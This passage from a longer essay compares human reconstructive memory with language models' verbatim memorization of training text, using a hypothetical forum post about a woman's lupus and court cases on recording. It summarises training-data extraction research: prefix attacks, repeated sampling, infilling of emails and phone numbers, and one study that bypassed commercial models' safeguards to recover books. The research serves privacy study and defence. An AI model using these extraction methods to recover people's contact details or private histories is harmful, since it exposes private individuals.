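The first meeting took place on 15 September 1972, the day a grand jury indicted seven men for the burglary, none of them senior. According to Dean, Nixon asked him to sit down, told him he had done a good job, and was pleased that the case had stopped with Gordon Liddy, a minor figure. Dean recalled answering that others had done harder things and that the matter might one day unravel. In the transcript, Nixon does none of this at the start, and Dean, instead of warning him, predicts that "nothing is going to come crashing down". Neisser judged that hardly a word of Dean's account of the opening was true, and that its gist was also wrong. Nixon did compliment Dean later in the meeting, for "putting your fingers in the leaks", but Dean forgot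 it. Neisser thought Dean was describing the meeting as he wished it had gone.

Senator Howard Baker pressed Dean for Nixon's exact words. Dean hedged at first, admitting that he had inferred Nixon's pleasure. As the questions continued, he began to vouch for particular phrases, insisting that he had told Nixon the matter had been "contained", a word that appears nowhere in the transcript. Neisser suspected that the cross-examination, which should have exposed these errors, made Dean more believable.

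Dean remembered the meeting of 21 March 1973 much better. He had asked to see Nixon alone to explain how dangerous the cover-up had become, and he did most of the talking for an hour. His testimony about that hour matched the transcript in substance, but he was remembering a report he had prepared beforehand and probably went over many times afterwards. He correctly recalled telling Nixon that a cancer was growing on the presidency, an image he had picked up the day before and used repeatedly in the meeting. He also recalled warning that the cancer would kill the President himself, which he had not said.

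Nixon's chief of staff, Robert Haldeman, then joined them for about 45 minutes, and Dean barely mentioned this part of the meeting to the Senate. Nixon had said repeatedly, before and after Haldeman came in, that he could find a million dollars to pay the convicted burglars, who were demanding money. Dean remembered the remark but placed it in a meeting eight days earlier, and the transcript of that meeting contains no such remark. He also described Nixon rolling back his chair and leaning over to Haldeman, and said that he recalled it "very vividly". Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin (2018) note that this rich detail drew memory researchers to his testimony.

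Dean was still right about the things that mattered most to the Senate. There was a cover-up, Nixon knew of it, and he was willing to pay for silence. Neisser coined the word *repisodic* for this kind of memory, in which what seems to be one episode stands for a series of similar ones. He compared it with an experiment in which people forgot the individual dot patterns they had studied but "remembered" the typical pattern, which nobody had shown them. Dean had similarly extracted what many conversations had in common and remembered it as a single conversation.

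One ambitious witness cannot show how everyone remembers, and Neisser guessed that Dean rebuilt the past more freely than most people do. But Dean's testimony is still evidence against assuming that human memory protects privacy because it is vague. He forgot nearly everything that did not matter to Nixon but remembered what ruined Nixon, and repetition helped him remember it. A stranger who reads the woman's post once does not get this repetition, but her employer, who sees her every day, may think of her illness each time.

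### Exact and exceptional memory

People can remember things word for word when they work at it. Many thousands of Muslims know the whole Koran by heart, actors memorize long parts, and old people can sing every verse of songs they learned at school. Metre, rhyme and melody help by limiting which word can come next, and learners usually have a text or a teacher to correct them. Without that correction, people can feel sure their recall is exact when it isn't. When Milman Parry and Albert Lord recorded epic singers in Yugoslavia in the 1930s, one singer told them he could repeat a song word for word after hearing it only once, but in the recordings he tells the same story in different words.

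People can also reproduce other people's material without knowing it, which psychologists call *cryptomnesia* or unconscious plagiarism. Defenders of AI training may cite it as evidence that readers copy too. Brown and Murphy ran the founding experiment in 1989. They had students in groups of four take turns naming examples of a category, then asked each student to recall only their own examples and to think of new ones. The Marginalian (2014), quoting a book by the psychologist Kellogg, reports that 75% of the students included at least one item from someone else when recalling their own, and 70% repeated an item already named when asked for new ones.

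These figures may overstate how often people are fooled. Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016), in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory*, point out that Brown and Murphy made each student give a fixed number of answers, so some may have filled the gaps with items they knew were not theirs. When Hollins and colleagues let people stop once they ran out, and also asked them to recall a partner's ideas, people credited their own ideas to their partner more often than they claimed their partner's. They were losing track of who had said what, with no particular tendency to claim other people's ideas.

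People are much more likely to mistake someone else's idea for their own after working on it. In the first experiment in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall* (Perfect and Stark, 2012), 27 students listened to one another's suggestions for using objects such as a brick or a shoe, then wrote down improvements to some of them. A week later, each student claimed as their own an average of about 1.4 of the others' ideas that had been improved and 0.3 that nobody had returned to. It made no difference whether the students had improved the ideas for their own use or for an older person's.

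All this concerns single words and short ideas, not whole passages. *Cryptomnesia and Plagiarism*, an article in a psychiatric journal, reports that unintended word-for-word plagiarism is rare and might occur in people with an excellent rote memory. It describes two possible cases and attributes one to the careless filing of a copied poem. The nurse may well come to think that she always asked patients with rashes about their joints, but she is very unlikely to write out the woman's post believing it to be her own.

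A few people can name the day of the week for almost any date since their mid-childhood and say what they did that day, and 97% of the details that can be checked are correct. Researchers call this ability *highly superior autobiographical memory*. One woman with it, given the date 19 October 1987, immediately said it was a Monday, the day of the stock market crash and of the death of the cellist Jacqueline du Pré. Patihis, Frenda and colleagues (2013), in *False memories in highly superior autobiographical memory individuals*, tested 20 people with this ability and 38 others of similar age and sex for the errors described above.

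People with exceptional memories also made memory errors. With word lists like Roediger and McDermott's, they wrongly recognised 70.3% of the related words that were not on the lists, against 70.8% for the comparison group, although they were better at recognising the words that had been on them. In another test, both groups looked at photographs of two thefts and then read accounts containing six false details. The exceptional group later chose an average of 2.65 of the false details, against 1.92 for the others. Asked about the plane that crashed in Pennsylvania on 11 September 2001, 20% of the exceptional group and 29% of the others reported having seen film of the crash, although no such film exists. With only 20 people in the exceptional group, small differences between the groups mean little, but the results make it unlikely that even the best natural memories work like recordings.

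One explanation of how the same process can produce both accurate and invented memories comes from a computer model built by Eleanor Spens and Neil Burgess, neuroscientists at University College London, in 2024. In the model, a fast memory stores an event and replays it to train a second network, which learns to generate events of that kind and gradually takes over much of recall. The second network can fill in the typical parts of an event, so it needs little stored detail about them, but it also tends to produce typical details when the event was odd. It made errors like those of the students in Roediger and McDermott's experiments.

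If people do recall in this way, the nurse and a language model both generate their accounts, but the woman's interests depend on what those accounts contain. A nurse who generates "a patient who took her rash for sunburn" doesn't identify her, though another process of the same general kind might generate her name.

### What reconstruction does for the person remembered

Other people's forgetting protects the woman without her having to do anything. A year after reading the post, the nurse could not reveal the woman's identity if she tried, because she no longer remembers the name or the village. She may not even know whether she read the story, heard it at work or saw it on television. Forgetting a source deprives an author of credit for an idea, but it helps a patient because a detail without a source is hard to trace to anyone.

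Faulty memory also leaves room for doubt. If a neighbour tells the woman's employer that she once wrote about having lupus, she can say he must be thinking of somebody else, and the employer knows that neighbours make such mistakes. Before the tapes came out, Nixon could dispute Dean's account in the same way. This doubt protects people who have done wrong as well as people who only want privacy. Whether that is good depends on what they are hiding, and few people would say that Nixon had a right to be protected by the flaws in Dean's memory.

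The protection is uneven, though. Strangers forget the woman quickly, but they were never likely to hurt her. The people with the most power over her life have the most reason to remember what they read, and will keep the substance even as they forget the exact words.

Reconstructive memory also causes harm. Dean attributed words to Nixon that he had not said, and did so confidently enough to survive cross-examination. Because the general accusation was true, his mistakes did Nixon little injustice. But an equally confident aide who had misunderstood events could have done the same to an innocent president, whose best defence would then have been the tapes. Someone who remembers the woman wrongly may tell others that she has a contagious disease, or attach her story to a different woman in the village, who then has only a rumour to deny. Exact retention is therefore usually worse than human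 memory for a person with a secret, but better for a person facing a false story.

### A reader with perfect recall

No known person remembers everything, but we can imagine one to see what perfect recall changes. Suppose that a retired proofreader remembers every sentence she has read, along with the date and the author's name. Out of curiosity, she reads the whole support forum, as any visitor may. Ten years later she could recite the woman's post with its spelling mistakes. She never mentions it, never looks the woman up, and treats her like anyone else if they meet, so she differs from the nurse only in what she remembers.

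It is hard to say how the proofreader has wronged the woman. The Ohio judges saw no sense in excusing Robert Martin for having a good memory, and it would be just as strange to treat a good memory as an offence when the person has done nothing with it. Anyone who objects to AI training on the basis of exact retention alone would therefore have to explain why it is innocent in the proofreader but wrong in a model.

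She seems to do the woman no wrong by remembering the post, even if she could choose to forget it. Suppose she can erase anything she has read at the end of each day but never bothers, and so keeps the woman's post along with the football scores. Her conduct still seems blameless, which is some evidence that people are free to remember because a memory they keep to themselves hurts nobody, and not merely because they cannot forget at will. We would judge her differently if she kept the post on purpose, in case the two of them ever competed for the same flat and she could tell the landlord about the illness, but then we would be blaming her for what she was preparing to do.

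Some people will still feel that the woman has a complaint. She might be distressed to learn that a stranger remembered her whole account of her worst year and could have let it go. Her distress would be reasonable, but it is hard to tell apart from fear of what the stranger might say. If she learned that the proofreader had died the day after reading the post, most of her reason for distress would presumably disappear, even though the proofreader had remembered every word until then. Any that remained would have to come from the reading itself, or from having a stranger know her so well even for a day.

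Perfect recall does make discretion harder. The nurse can tell a student about a patient who mistook her rash for sunburn without identifying her, because the nurse has forgotten the rest. The proofreader has to leave out the name, the village and the job each time. If she slips, people who know about her memory will believe her, and the woman she read about will not be able to say that the proofreader must have misremembered. The proofreader has to take more care than the nurse, even though she did nothing wrong by reading.

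Now suppose that whenever someone says the first few words of anything she has read, she cannot help finishing the passage aloud. A neighbour who happens to say "I thought the rash was" may hear the whole post, name included. Her memory is no better than before, but anyone can now learn the woman's story from her, including people who never visited the forum. If she knew this about herself, she would have a good reason not to read the forum, or not to spend her days where strangers could talk to her. Reading it and then taking a job at an enquiry desk would be reckless, even if she wished the woman well and never chose to repeat a word. How reckless would depend on how often people happened to say the right opening words and how much she then recited.

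## Verbatim memorization in models

Researchers can measure how much of its training text a language model recites when someone supplies the right opening words. How often this happens in ordinary use is harder to know, because usually only the companies that run chatbots see what people type into them.

### Prefixes and suffixes

The usual test splits 100 consecutive tokens of a model's training text into a *prefix* and a *suffix* of 50 tokens (about 38 English words) each. The tester prompts the model with the prefix and checks whether it returns the suffix. With the woman's forum post, the prefix might end at "I thought the rash was", and the suffix would begin with the sunburn and continue into her two-year search for a doctor.

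At every step the model gives each possible next token a probability, and the software picks one. In *greedy decoding* it always picks the most probable token, so a given prefix always leads to the same continuation, which either matches the suffix or doesn't. Chatbots usually pick at random, with likelier tokens coming up more often, and the same prefix can then lead to the suffix on one attempt and to something else on the next. A finer test therefore computes the probability of the whole suffix:

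P(suffix | prefix) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀

Here *p*₁ is the probability of the suffix's first token after the prefix, *p*₂ is the probability of its second token after the prefix and the first token, and so on. If each probability is 0.99, the product is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. If each is 0.9, the product is about half of one percent, and at 0.5 it is less than one in a thousand trillion. A model that has only learned how people write about rashes will often give the right next token a moderate probability, but the product of fifty moderate probabilities is close to zero, so the model has to be nearly certain at nearly every step to recite a passage.

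Training pushes the model towards that certainty. The loss on a token with probability *p* is −ln *p*, so the probability of the fifty-token suffix is *e*^(−total loss). The total loss is about 0.5 if each token has probability 0.99, and 5.3 if each has probability 0.9. Lowering the loss on the woman's post therefore also makes the post easier to extract.

Repeated attempts can extract a memorized suffix even when the model is unlikely to produce it on any one attempt. If P is the probability of getting the suffix on each attempt, the chance of getting it at least once in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ. When P is 0.5%, about 600 attempts give a 95% chance of success, and a program can make that many in minutes.

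*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) counts a passage as extractable if the model has at least a 0.001 probability of generating it exactly from the prefix, which requires an average probability of about 0.87 per token. Given the prefix of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, an early Llama model returns the exact suffix about once in every seven attempts. Greedy decoding returns a slightly different version, so a test that relied on it would have missed the passage. If continuations within five tokens of the original also count, the chance is at least 72%. Many of the differences are trivial, such as a space after a dash. A medical history with such differences would still expose the patient, but one wrong digit in a phone number makes it somebody else's.

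Verbatim memorization means that a model's weights store a passage word for word, and extraction means getting the model to output it. A model can memorize a passage that nobody ever extracts, so a failed extraction does not show that the model hasn't memorized the passage.

### Personal details from GPT-2

The demonstration that made the subject prominent used GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, which is small by present standards. OpenAI had trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Many researchers assumed that such models memorized almost nothing, because their loss was only slightly lower on training text than on text they had not seen. For GPT-2, the difference was about 10%.

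Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, had GPT-2 generate 600,000 samples of text. They selected 1,800 to which GPT-2 assigned an unusually high probability compared with a simpler measure, such as the probability from a smaller model or the text's compressed size. With OpenAI's help, they confirmed that 604 of these were word for word from the training data. Of the 604, 46 named individuals who were not in the news, and 16 contained private people's contact details. One contained a person's full name, street address, email address, phone number and fax number, which the person had put online as the contact for a software project. Another listed the usernames of six people in an online chat that appeared in only one training document.

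The gap in average loss had hidden this because GPT-2 had memorized very little of the typical page and a great deal of a few pages. The average does not reflect how much it memorized about the people on those few. The 604 memorized samples are only 0.1% of those generated, but Carlini and colleagues checked just 1,800 and thought the true number was much higher. They also found that GPT-2 could still reproduce text from pages that had since vanished from the web. If the woman deletes her post, it will be gone from the forum, but a model that has memorized it will not change.

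### Why training keeps rare facts

The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) that accuracy sometimes depends on memorizing. His argument concerns programs that label examples, such as photographs of birds with the names of their species. In his definition, a program memorizes an example's label if it gets that example right after training on it but would probably get it wrong after training only on the others.

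Real datasets usually have a *long tail*, in which a few kinds of example appear often and a great many appear only once or twice. Suppose a dataset contains thousands of photographs of sparrows and one of a rare warbler. The sparrows don't help a model recognise warblers, so it will recognise the next warbler only if it has fitted that one photograph. Other one-off photographs are useless, such as a mislabelled sparrow. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on memorization, explains that such mistakes are statistically indistinguishable from useful rare examples during training. A model that ignored every one-off example would avoid the mistakes but fail on the whole tail, so a model that comes close to the best possible accuracy has to fit them all, including the useless ones.

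The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports that later experiments on images and language supported the theory, but cautions that the theoretical settings may not carry over to more typical data. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes further than Feldman and suggests that memorized rare examples also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

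Facts about private people are among the rarest in training data. Thousands of pages mention that lupus can cause a rash, and a model can learn it from any of them. Perhaps only one page names a particular woman's village, and nothing else in the data makes that village likelier than another. Her phone number is even harder to predict, because its digits follow almost no rule that a model could learn. Training can lower the loss on such details only by making the model memorize them.

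Feldman's argument is still a weaker excuse for developers than it seems. Memorizing the warbler helps a model because there will be other warblers, but no other patient will have the woman's phone number, so memorizing it only helps the model recite it. As with the mislabelled sparrow, the argument explains why the model memorizes her number but doesn't show that it needs to. The training algorithm cannot distinguish examples worth memorizing from those that aren't, but the people who assemble the data often can, and they can delete phone numbers before training.

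Deleting them is not simple, though. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) describes software for finding email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (the numbers that identify computers on a network) in a large public training set. It did better than the best earlier tool of its kind, but most of what it flagged as phone numbers was something else. Such software also looks for strings with a recognisable format, which the woman's account of her marriage doesn't have.

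They then checked 483 genuine details that the software had found by hand, and gave the text before each one to models from the Pythia family, whose developers published the training data and snapshots of the models throughout training. The largest model tested, with 6.9 billion weights, completed 13.6% of the details exactly, including almost 20% of the email addresses and 14% of the IP addresses, but only 3% to 5% of the phone numbers. The smallest, with 160 million weights, still completed 2.7%.

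*Beyond Disclosure* (2026) lists repetition, longer prompts, and rare or unique text, along with model size, as factors that increase memorization. Repetition and rarity seem contradictory, and it is puzzling that a passage that appeared only once or twice in training can still be memorized after billions of later adjustments to the weights.

In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) used snapshots of the Pythia models to study how memorization develops during training. They compared the loss on memorized passages with the loss on passages that the finished model could not complete. For memorized passages that occur more than five times in the training data, the loss fell below that of the comparison passages after 256 of the 143,000 training steps. For those that occur five times or fewer, it did so after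 about 1,000 steps, less than 1% of the way through training. Much of the memorization thus took place while the model was still learning basic grammar.

Afterwards, training on other text kept pushing the weights in directions that undid the memorization of the repeated passages, which stayed memorized because they kept recurring. Those weight changes hardly affected the rare passages, so they stayed memorized without repetition. Eichin and colleagues studied only 32 passages of each kind, on models far smaller than today's chatbots, and estimated the effects from snapshots. If the pattern holds more widely, the volume of other text protects the woman less than it seems to. Most passages that occur once are never memorized, but one that is may stay memorized despite later training.

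### Novels, encyclopedia articles and office email

Commercial models have safeguards meant to stop them reciting memorized text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract thirteen books from four such models in August and September 2025, starting from a short passage at the beginning of each book. They bypassed some of the models' safeguards. To rule out coincidence, they counted only near-exact stretches of at least 100 words. They recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. The longest unbroken stretch was 9,070 words. They recovered nothing from a novel published after all four companies had finished collecting their data.

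Most of the runs produced 10% of a book or less, and Ahmed and colleagues warn against ranking the models, because they tested each under different conditions. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, and a more intensive test extracted more text, so its 4.0% reflects its safeguards more than what its weights hold. A famous novel is also a poor stand-in for a forum post, because the web is full of copies of *Harry Potter* and quotations from it, while the woman's post may exist in one place.

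Models reproduce ordinary pages much less often. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion weights, on passages from 10,000 Wikipedia articles in its training data. Greedy decoding returned the exact suffix for 0.61% of them. The share rose to 1.42% when they counted every suffix with a probability of at least 0.001, and to 2.57%, about four times the first figure, when they also counted near-exact versions. The figures were close to zero for articles written after OLMo 2's training. Extraction also increased with model size. The number of extractable passages from *The Great Gatsby* rose from 240 in the smallest Llama 2 model to 4,324 in the largest, which has ten times as many weights.

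*Diffusion language models*, a newer type of model, can fill gaps anywhere in a text instead of only continuing it. They start with blanks and replace them over many steps, using the words on both sides. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, Wang and Asokan (2026) further trained two of these models, LLaDA and Dream, on 10,000 emails from Enron, an energy company whose staff's messages became public after it collapsed. They then gave the models messages with only the personal details blanked out. LLaDA filled in 40.5% of the email addresses and 28.9% of the phone numbers exactly, while Dream filled in 10.8% and 35.8%. Before the extra training, LLaDA's rates were 1.4% and 0.3%.

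Those rates come from training with five passes over a small set of messages. They show what can happen when an organization such as a hospital adapts a model to its own files, not how much a general chatbot retains from the web. A conventional model of similar size recovered even more of the email addresses, about half, when Wang and Asokan let it use the words after the gap as well as those before.

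One objection to all these experiments is that the tester already has the page, since anyone who can supply the 50 tokens before the woman's phone number could have read on to the number itself. This is fair for most of the tests on public text, where the person suffers almost no harm. It fails when the original has disappeared, as some of the pages GPT-2 was trained on had, or when someone has a copy with the private parts blacked out, the situation Wang and Asokan had in mind. It also doesn't apply to the contact details that Carlini and colleagues found, because they didn't know what was in the training data.

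### Matches that prove nothing

A model's output can match its training text without the model having memorized it. A chatbot asked to repeat a sentence will usually do so, whether or not it trained on that sentence. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) trained their own model so that they would know what it had seen, then repeated other researchers' experiment using text that did not appear verbatim in the training data. The model completed 74.4% of the test sequences word for word. Some researchers have concluded from results like this that extracting text from a model is unreliable evidence of memorization.

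Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, think that this goes too far, partly because text that looks new may have near-copies in the training data. But they accept that a match alone proves nothing, and they propose comparing each training passage with similar passages that the model cannot have seen. The comparison passages should come from the same kind of source and have the same length, and the tester has to treat them in exactly the same way. If *N* of them serve as controls, the test computes

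(1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the passage) ÷ (*N* + 1)

where a passage's score is, for instance, the probability of its suffix. With 5,000 controls, of which none scores as high, the result is 1/5,001, or about 0.02%. A low value means that ordinary predictability is a poor explanation. Asking a model to repeat a sentence then counts for nothing, because the controls score just as well.

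A test on OLMo 2 used 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from articles written later. When the model had to supply only the next ten tokens, it got 7.54% of the training passages right and 1.84% of the new ones. The model therefore matched about a quarter of the apparent extraction rate on text it had not been trained on. With 50-token suffixes, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single passage that turned out to have been in the training data. Long matches are therefore much stronger evidence of memorization than short ones.

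Memorization of personal data is awkward to study because email addresses and phone numbers are short. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested three multilingual models in 32 languages, giving them the text that came just before an email address or phone number in the training data. The largest model produced about 1% of the addresses and 0.2% of the phone numbers. When it got an address right, the prompt already contained a string that matched, on average, 90% of the address, often because the person's name came just before it. Many of the phone numbers it got right followed a fax number that differed by a digit or two. When Luo and colleagues kept only the cases in which the prompt contained few clues to the answer, success fell almost to zero in every language.

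Subramani and colleagues made no such comparison, so some of their 13.6% may be good guesses. However, Luo and colleagues tested older models that recite little, and their result does not refute the other evidence. LLaDA could guess only 1.4% of the Enron addresses before it trained on them. GPT-2 returned a string of 87 random characters that occurred in a single document, which it could not have guessed. Short strings are often weaker evidence of memorization because they are easier to predict. A correct phone number with no similar number nearby is far better evidence than a correct address made up of somebody's first name, surname and employer.

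The controls also show that some memorized text is almost impossible to extract. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in the training data of Llama 3.1, with a later book by the same author. By this standard, the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 had memorized 68.5% of the novel. Only 12.3% was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts, and for the passages they found hardest to extract, a program making a thousand attempts a second would need several times the age of the universe. They suggest reserving the term "extractable memorization" for text that someone could realistically obtain. Whether weights that hold such unreachable text legally contain personal data is a separate question. The reader with perfect recall who never repeated a word of the woman's post seemed to do her no wrong, and a model that could not be made to repeat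 it in the lifetime of the universe keeps it at least as private.

### Reciting, associating, generalising and inventing

Verbatim memorization is only one way a chatbot can give out information about the woman. In that case it recites her post or a recognisable piece of it. It may instead link her name to lupus and, when asked about her, say she has it in words that appear nowhere in the training data. It may guess from general patterns, for example that she is often tired because many people with lupus are, or that her work address follows the same pattern as her colleagues'. It may also make something up. A guess can correctly reveal something she never disclosed, which raises separate problems.

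In tests that isolate association, models have so far been weak at linking people to their personal details. When Luo and colleagues gave their models a person's name, or a name and one other detail, and asked for an email address, fewer than one in a thousand attempts succeeded. For phone numbers, fewer than one in ten thousand did. Much larger models probably do better, particularly for people described on many pages.

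These differences affect what would help the person. If a chatbot recites the woman's post, leaving every copy of it out of the training data would have prevented this. If the chatbot guesses her work address from the pattern of her colleagues' addresses, removing every page about her would not prevent the guess. An acquaintance could make the same guess without having read anything she wrote.

Removing data may not stop a model from inventing claims about people either. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had killed two of his sons and gone to prison for 21 years, according to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*. None of this had happened, but the answer did give the right number and sex of his children and the right home town, as the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim*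 (2025) reports. Holmen, who said that "some think that there is no smoke without fire," complained to Norway's data protection authority with the help of noyb, an Austrian privacy group. The group could not determine why the chatbot had produced the story, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces GDPR complaint over ChatGPT's defamatory AI hallucinations*.

A plausible but unconfirmed explanation is that the model had little information about Holmen and filled the gap with typical material. Ordinary people's names often get into the news because of a crime, so a crime story is a likely continuation. If so, more training data about him might have protected him, and deleting what there was could have made invention more likely. The three correct details may have been memorized or lucky guesses. They made the false part more believable, much as John Dean's precise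 details made his testimony more believable to the Senate.

Models also join pieces of genuine text into false statements. Carlini and colleagues found that GPT-2 wrote a news story about the real murder of a woman in 2013 and attributed the crime to a victim of the 2016 Orlando nightclub shooting. Another sample began with a pornography producer's online biography and then falsely described an American fashion model as a pornographic actress. The students who reported broken glass in a film that showed none had similarly merged what they saw with what they heard afterwards.

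Holmen is still worse off in one respect than someone whose neighbour spreads a false story about him, because that person can ask the neighbour to take it back. A chatbot that picks its words at random may produce the story for one user and a different answer for the next, so Holmen cannot know who has seen it or what exactly they read. However, a developer can change a chatbot for all its users at once, while nobody can correct a rumour across a whole village at once.

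### People who recite and models that recite

People and models both produce most of their output from general patterns, and both can also reproduce text verbatim. People mainly recite what they have chosen to rehearse, and almost nobody chooses a stranger's address. Models don't make this choice. A model can recite famous novels because they appear many times on the web, but it may also memorize contact details from a single page because it could not have predicted them from general patterns. Training yields general lessons, but in a small share of cases the model also retains identifying details that a person would probably forget.

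A model that memorizes only a small share of its training data can still memorize a lot. Subramani and colleagues estimate that their public training set contains about 12.6 million email addresses, counting repeats. If the Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights could complete 20% of them, as it did in the hand-checked sample, that would be about 2.5 million. Even if nine in ten of those were good guesses, about 250,000 memorized addresses would remain. The estimate is rough, because the sample was small and many of the addresses surely belong to businesses. Still, no human reader memorizes nearly that many, not even the few people who can say what they did on almost any day of their adult lives.

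A person who recites something can usually tell who is listening, but a chatbot answers anyone with an account, including the employer from whom the woman most wants to hide her diagnosis. For now, he would have to type something close to the words before the passage, or be lucky with her name, and the tests suggest that neither is likely to work. That protection depends on the model, the prompt and the safeguards, and it weakens as models grow. The proofreader who could not help finishing other people's sentences was reckless to take a job at an enquiry desk because she knew about her habit. Developers have known since at least 2020 that their models can recite training data. They can delete contact details before training, remove repeated pages, and test what the finished model recites before they release it, and a company that skips these steps has less excuse than the proofreader.

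## Whether a model is more like a mind or a record

Anyone who hears the proofreader finish a line from the woman's post has only the proofreader's word that the woman wrote it. A printout of the forum would prove it without the proofreader's word. Judges argued about this difference between remembering and recording long before anyone trained a language model, and two US Supreme Court cases show most of why it matters.

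### A bribe, a neighbour and a phone company

In October 1961, a tax agent named Roger Davis told German Lopez, who ran an inn in North Falmouth, Massachusetts, that he probably owed a tax on places that offered dancing. According to Davis, Lopez put $420 on the desk and asked him to drop the case. Davis reported this and went back three days later with a wire recorder in his pocket. Lopez gave him another $200 and offered Davis's family a free weekend at the inn. At the trial, Davis described both meetings from memory, and the prosecution used the recording of the second to support his account.

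In *Lopez v. United States* (1963), Lopez argued that an agent's recording of their conversation violated his constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. Justice John Harlan, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court's majority, answered that the agent, Davis, could lawfully have repeated the whole conversation from memory. Lopez was therefore claiming a right "to rely on possible flaws in the agent's memory", and Harlan saw no such right. He wrote that someone who offers a bribe takes the risk that the offer will be accurately reproduced in court, "whether by faultless memory or mechanical recording".

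Justice William Brennan, dissenting with two colleagues, thought a recording could persuade jurors in a way that memory can't. Jurors believe an agent's account or notes only as far as they trust the agent, but they believe a recording because they trust the machine. Brennan also thought a speaker could guard against disloyal listeners by choosing them carefully, and he accepted the remaining risk as part of living among other people. But a speaker can guard against a hidden recorder only by staying silent, and Brennan feared that people who could never rule one out would stop talking freely.

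Chief Justice Earl Warren voted with Harlan but worried about cases like *On Lee* (1952), in which the government had sent an informer with a hidden transmitter into a suspect's laundry. At trial it called the agent who had listened from the pavement instead of the informer, so the defence could not question the informer about how he had got the suspect to talk. Warren accepted the use of a recording to support a witness's testimony, but objected to using one in place of the witness.

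Harlan's comparison holds for accuracy, since a Davis with the proofreader's memory would have repeated the same words that the recorder captured. But Lopez could still have called him a liar, and the jury would have had to decide whom to believe. Few people will feel that Lopez deserved that chance. Brennan answered that a protection has to cover the guilty to cover anybody, just as limits on searching homes also help a murderer hide his weapon.

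Fifty-five years later, in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court gave more weight to the difference. Phone companies keep time-stamped logs of the antennas each phone connects to. Prosecutors investigating a string of robberies in and around Detroit obtained 127 days of Timothy Carpenter's logs, nearly 13,000 location points, under court orders that required less evidence than a warrant. Five of the nine justices ruled that obtaining the logs was a search. Chief Justice John Roberts contrasted the companies with "the nosy neighbor who keeps an eye on comings and goings", writing that the companies "are ever alert, and their memory is nearly infallible" (quoted in the law firm Dechert's analysis, *Privacy of Cell Location Data*).

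A neighbour notices some of what one household does and forgets most of it. Phone companies logged everyone's movements before anyone was suspected, so the police could later trace where Carpenter had been during months when nobody was watching him. The UNC School of Government's *Carpenter v. United States* summarises the ruling as covering records that give "a comprehensive chronicle" of someone's past movements, so it might not have covered a few sightings from a phone log.

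Dissenting in *Carpenter v. United States*, Alito (2018) distinguished police rummaging through someone's home from an order requiring a company to look through its own files, and he pointed out that the files belonged to the phone companies, not to Carpenter. He traced such orders back to the summons that English courts used to make witnesses say what they knew, which one court had adapted by the early seventeenth century to make them bring their papers too. So human memory was never out of a court's reach. A judge could order the nurse to testify about the woman's illness, but she could report only what she still remembered, and nobody could search her memory for every patient with a rash.

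### Fidelity, persistence, access and copying

A *record* is a stored trace that others can check. It closely matches the original and lasts until somebody destroys it. People can consult it without relying on its keeper and copy it without loss. Human memory mostly lacks these four properties.

An exact record can hurt the woman by exposing a secret or help her by refuting a false story. She is worst off when people trust a record as exact and it isn't. Brennan saw this danger in tape recordings. He described an experiment in which the lawyer Samuel Dash recorded a political speech and had a sound studio edit it until it meant the opposite. Hours of studying the sound waves on film revealed no sure sign of the editing. Language models create a similar problem without anyone intending it. They reproduce a small share of their training text exactly and otherwise generate new wording in the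 same fluent style, so a user cannot tell from the answer which he is reading. A user who treats the chatbot as a record may believe an invention about her. If he treats it as gossip instead, she can deny even an exact quotation, and this attitude may spread as more people learn that chatbots make things up.

Persistence matters to her because her life changes. She may divorce, or find a treatment that works, and want people to deal with her as she is now. The nurse's impressions would fade or give way to newer ones. A finished model's weights do not change, so a model that has memorized her account will describe the same bad years for as long as anyone runs it. Companies do retire models, often quickly, and if she deletes her post, the training data for later models might not include it. But Common Crawl keeps its old collections, and a developer who reuses one will train on posts their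 writers deleted years ago.

Access by others most troubled Brennan and Warren, because it removes the keeper's judgement and the chance to question the keeper. A nurse can decide not to answer the woman's employer, but a chatbot will answer him as it would anyone else unless the company has built in a check. However, a model has no index. A clerk can find the woman's file under her surname, whereas a chatbot's user has to find a prompt that produces the text, and even the developer cannot list what the weights hold about her.

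A model has no index of the people in its training data, which protects a person from strangers but also keeps her from finding out what the model contains about her. European law entitles people to see the data an organisation holds about them. If the data is in a file, the organisation can copy it. For a model, Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025) suggest in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* that the developer could run a set of standard prompts about the person, or let her suggest her own. The developer would have to add that no search can find everything and that some of the answers may be invented.

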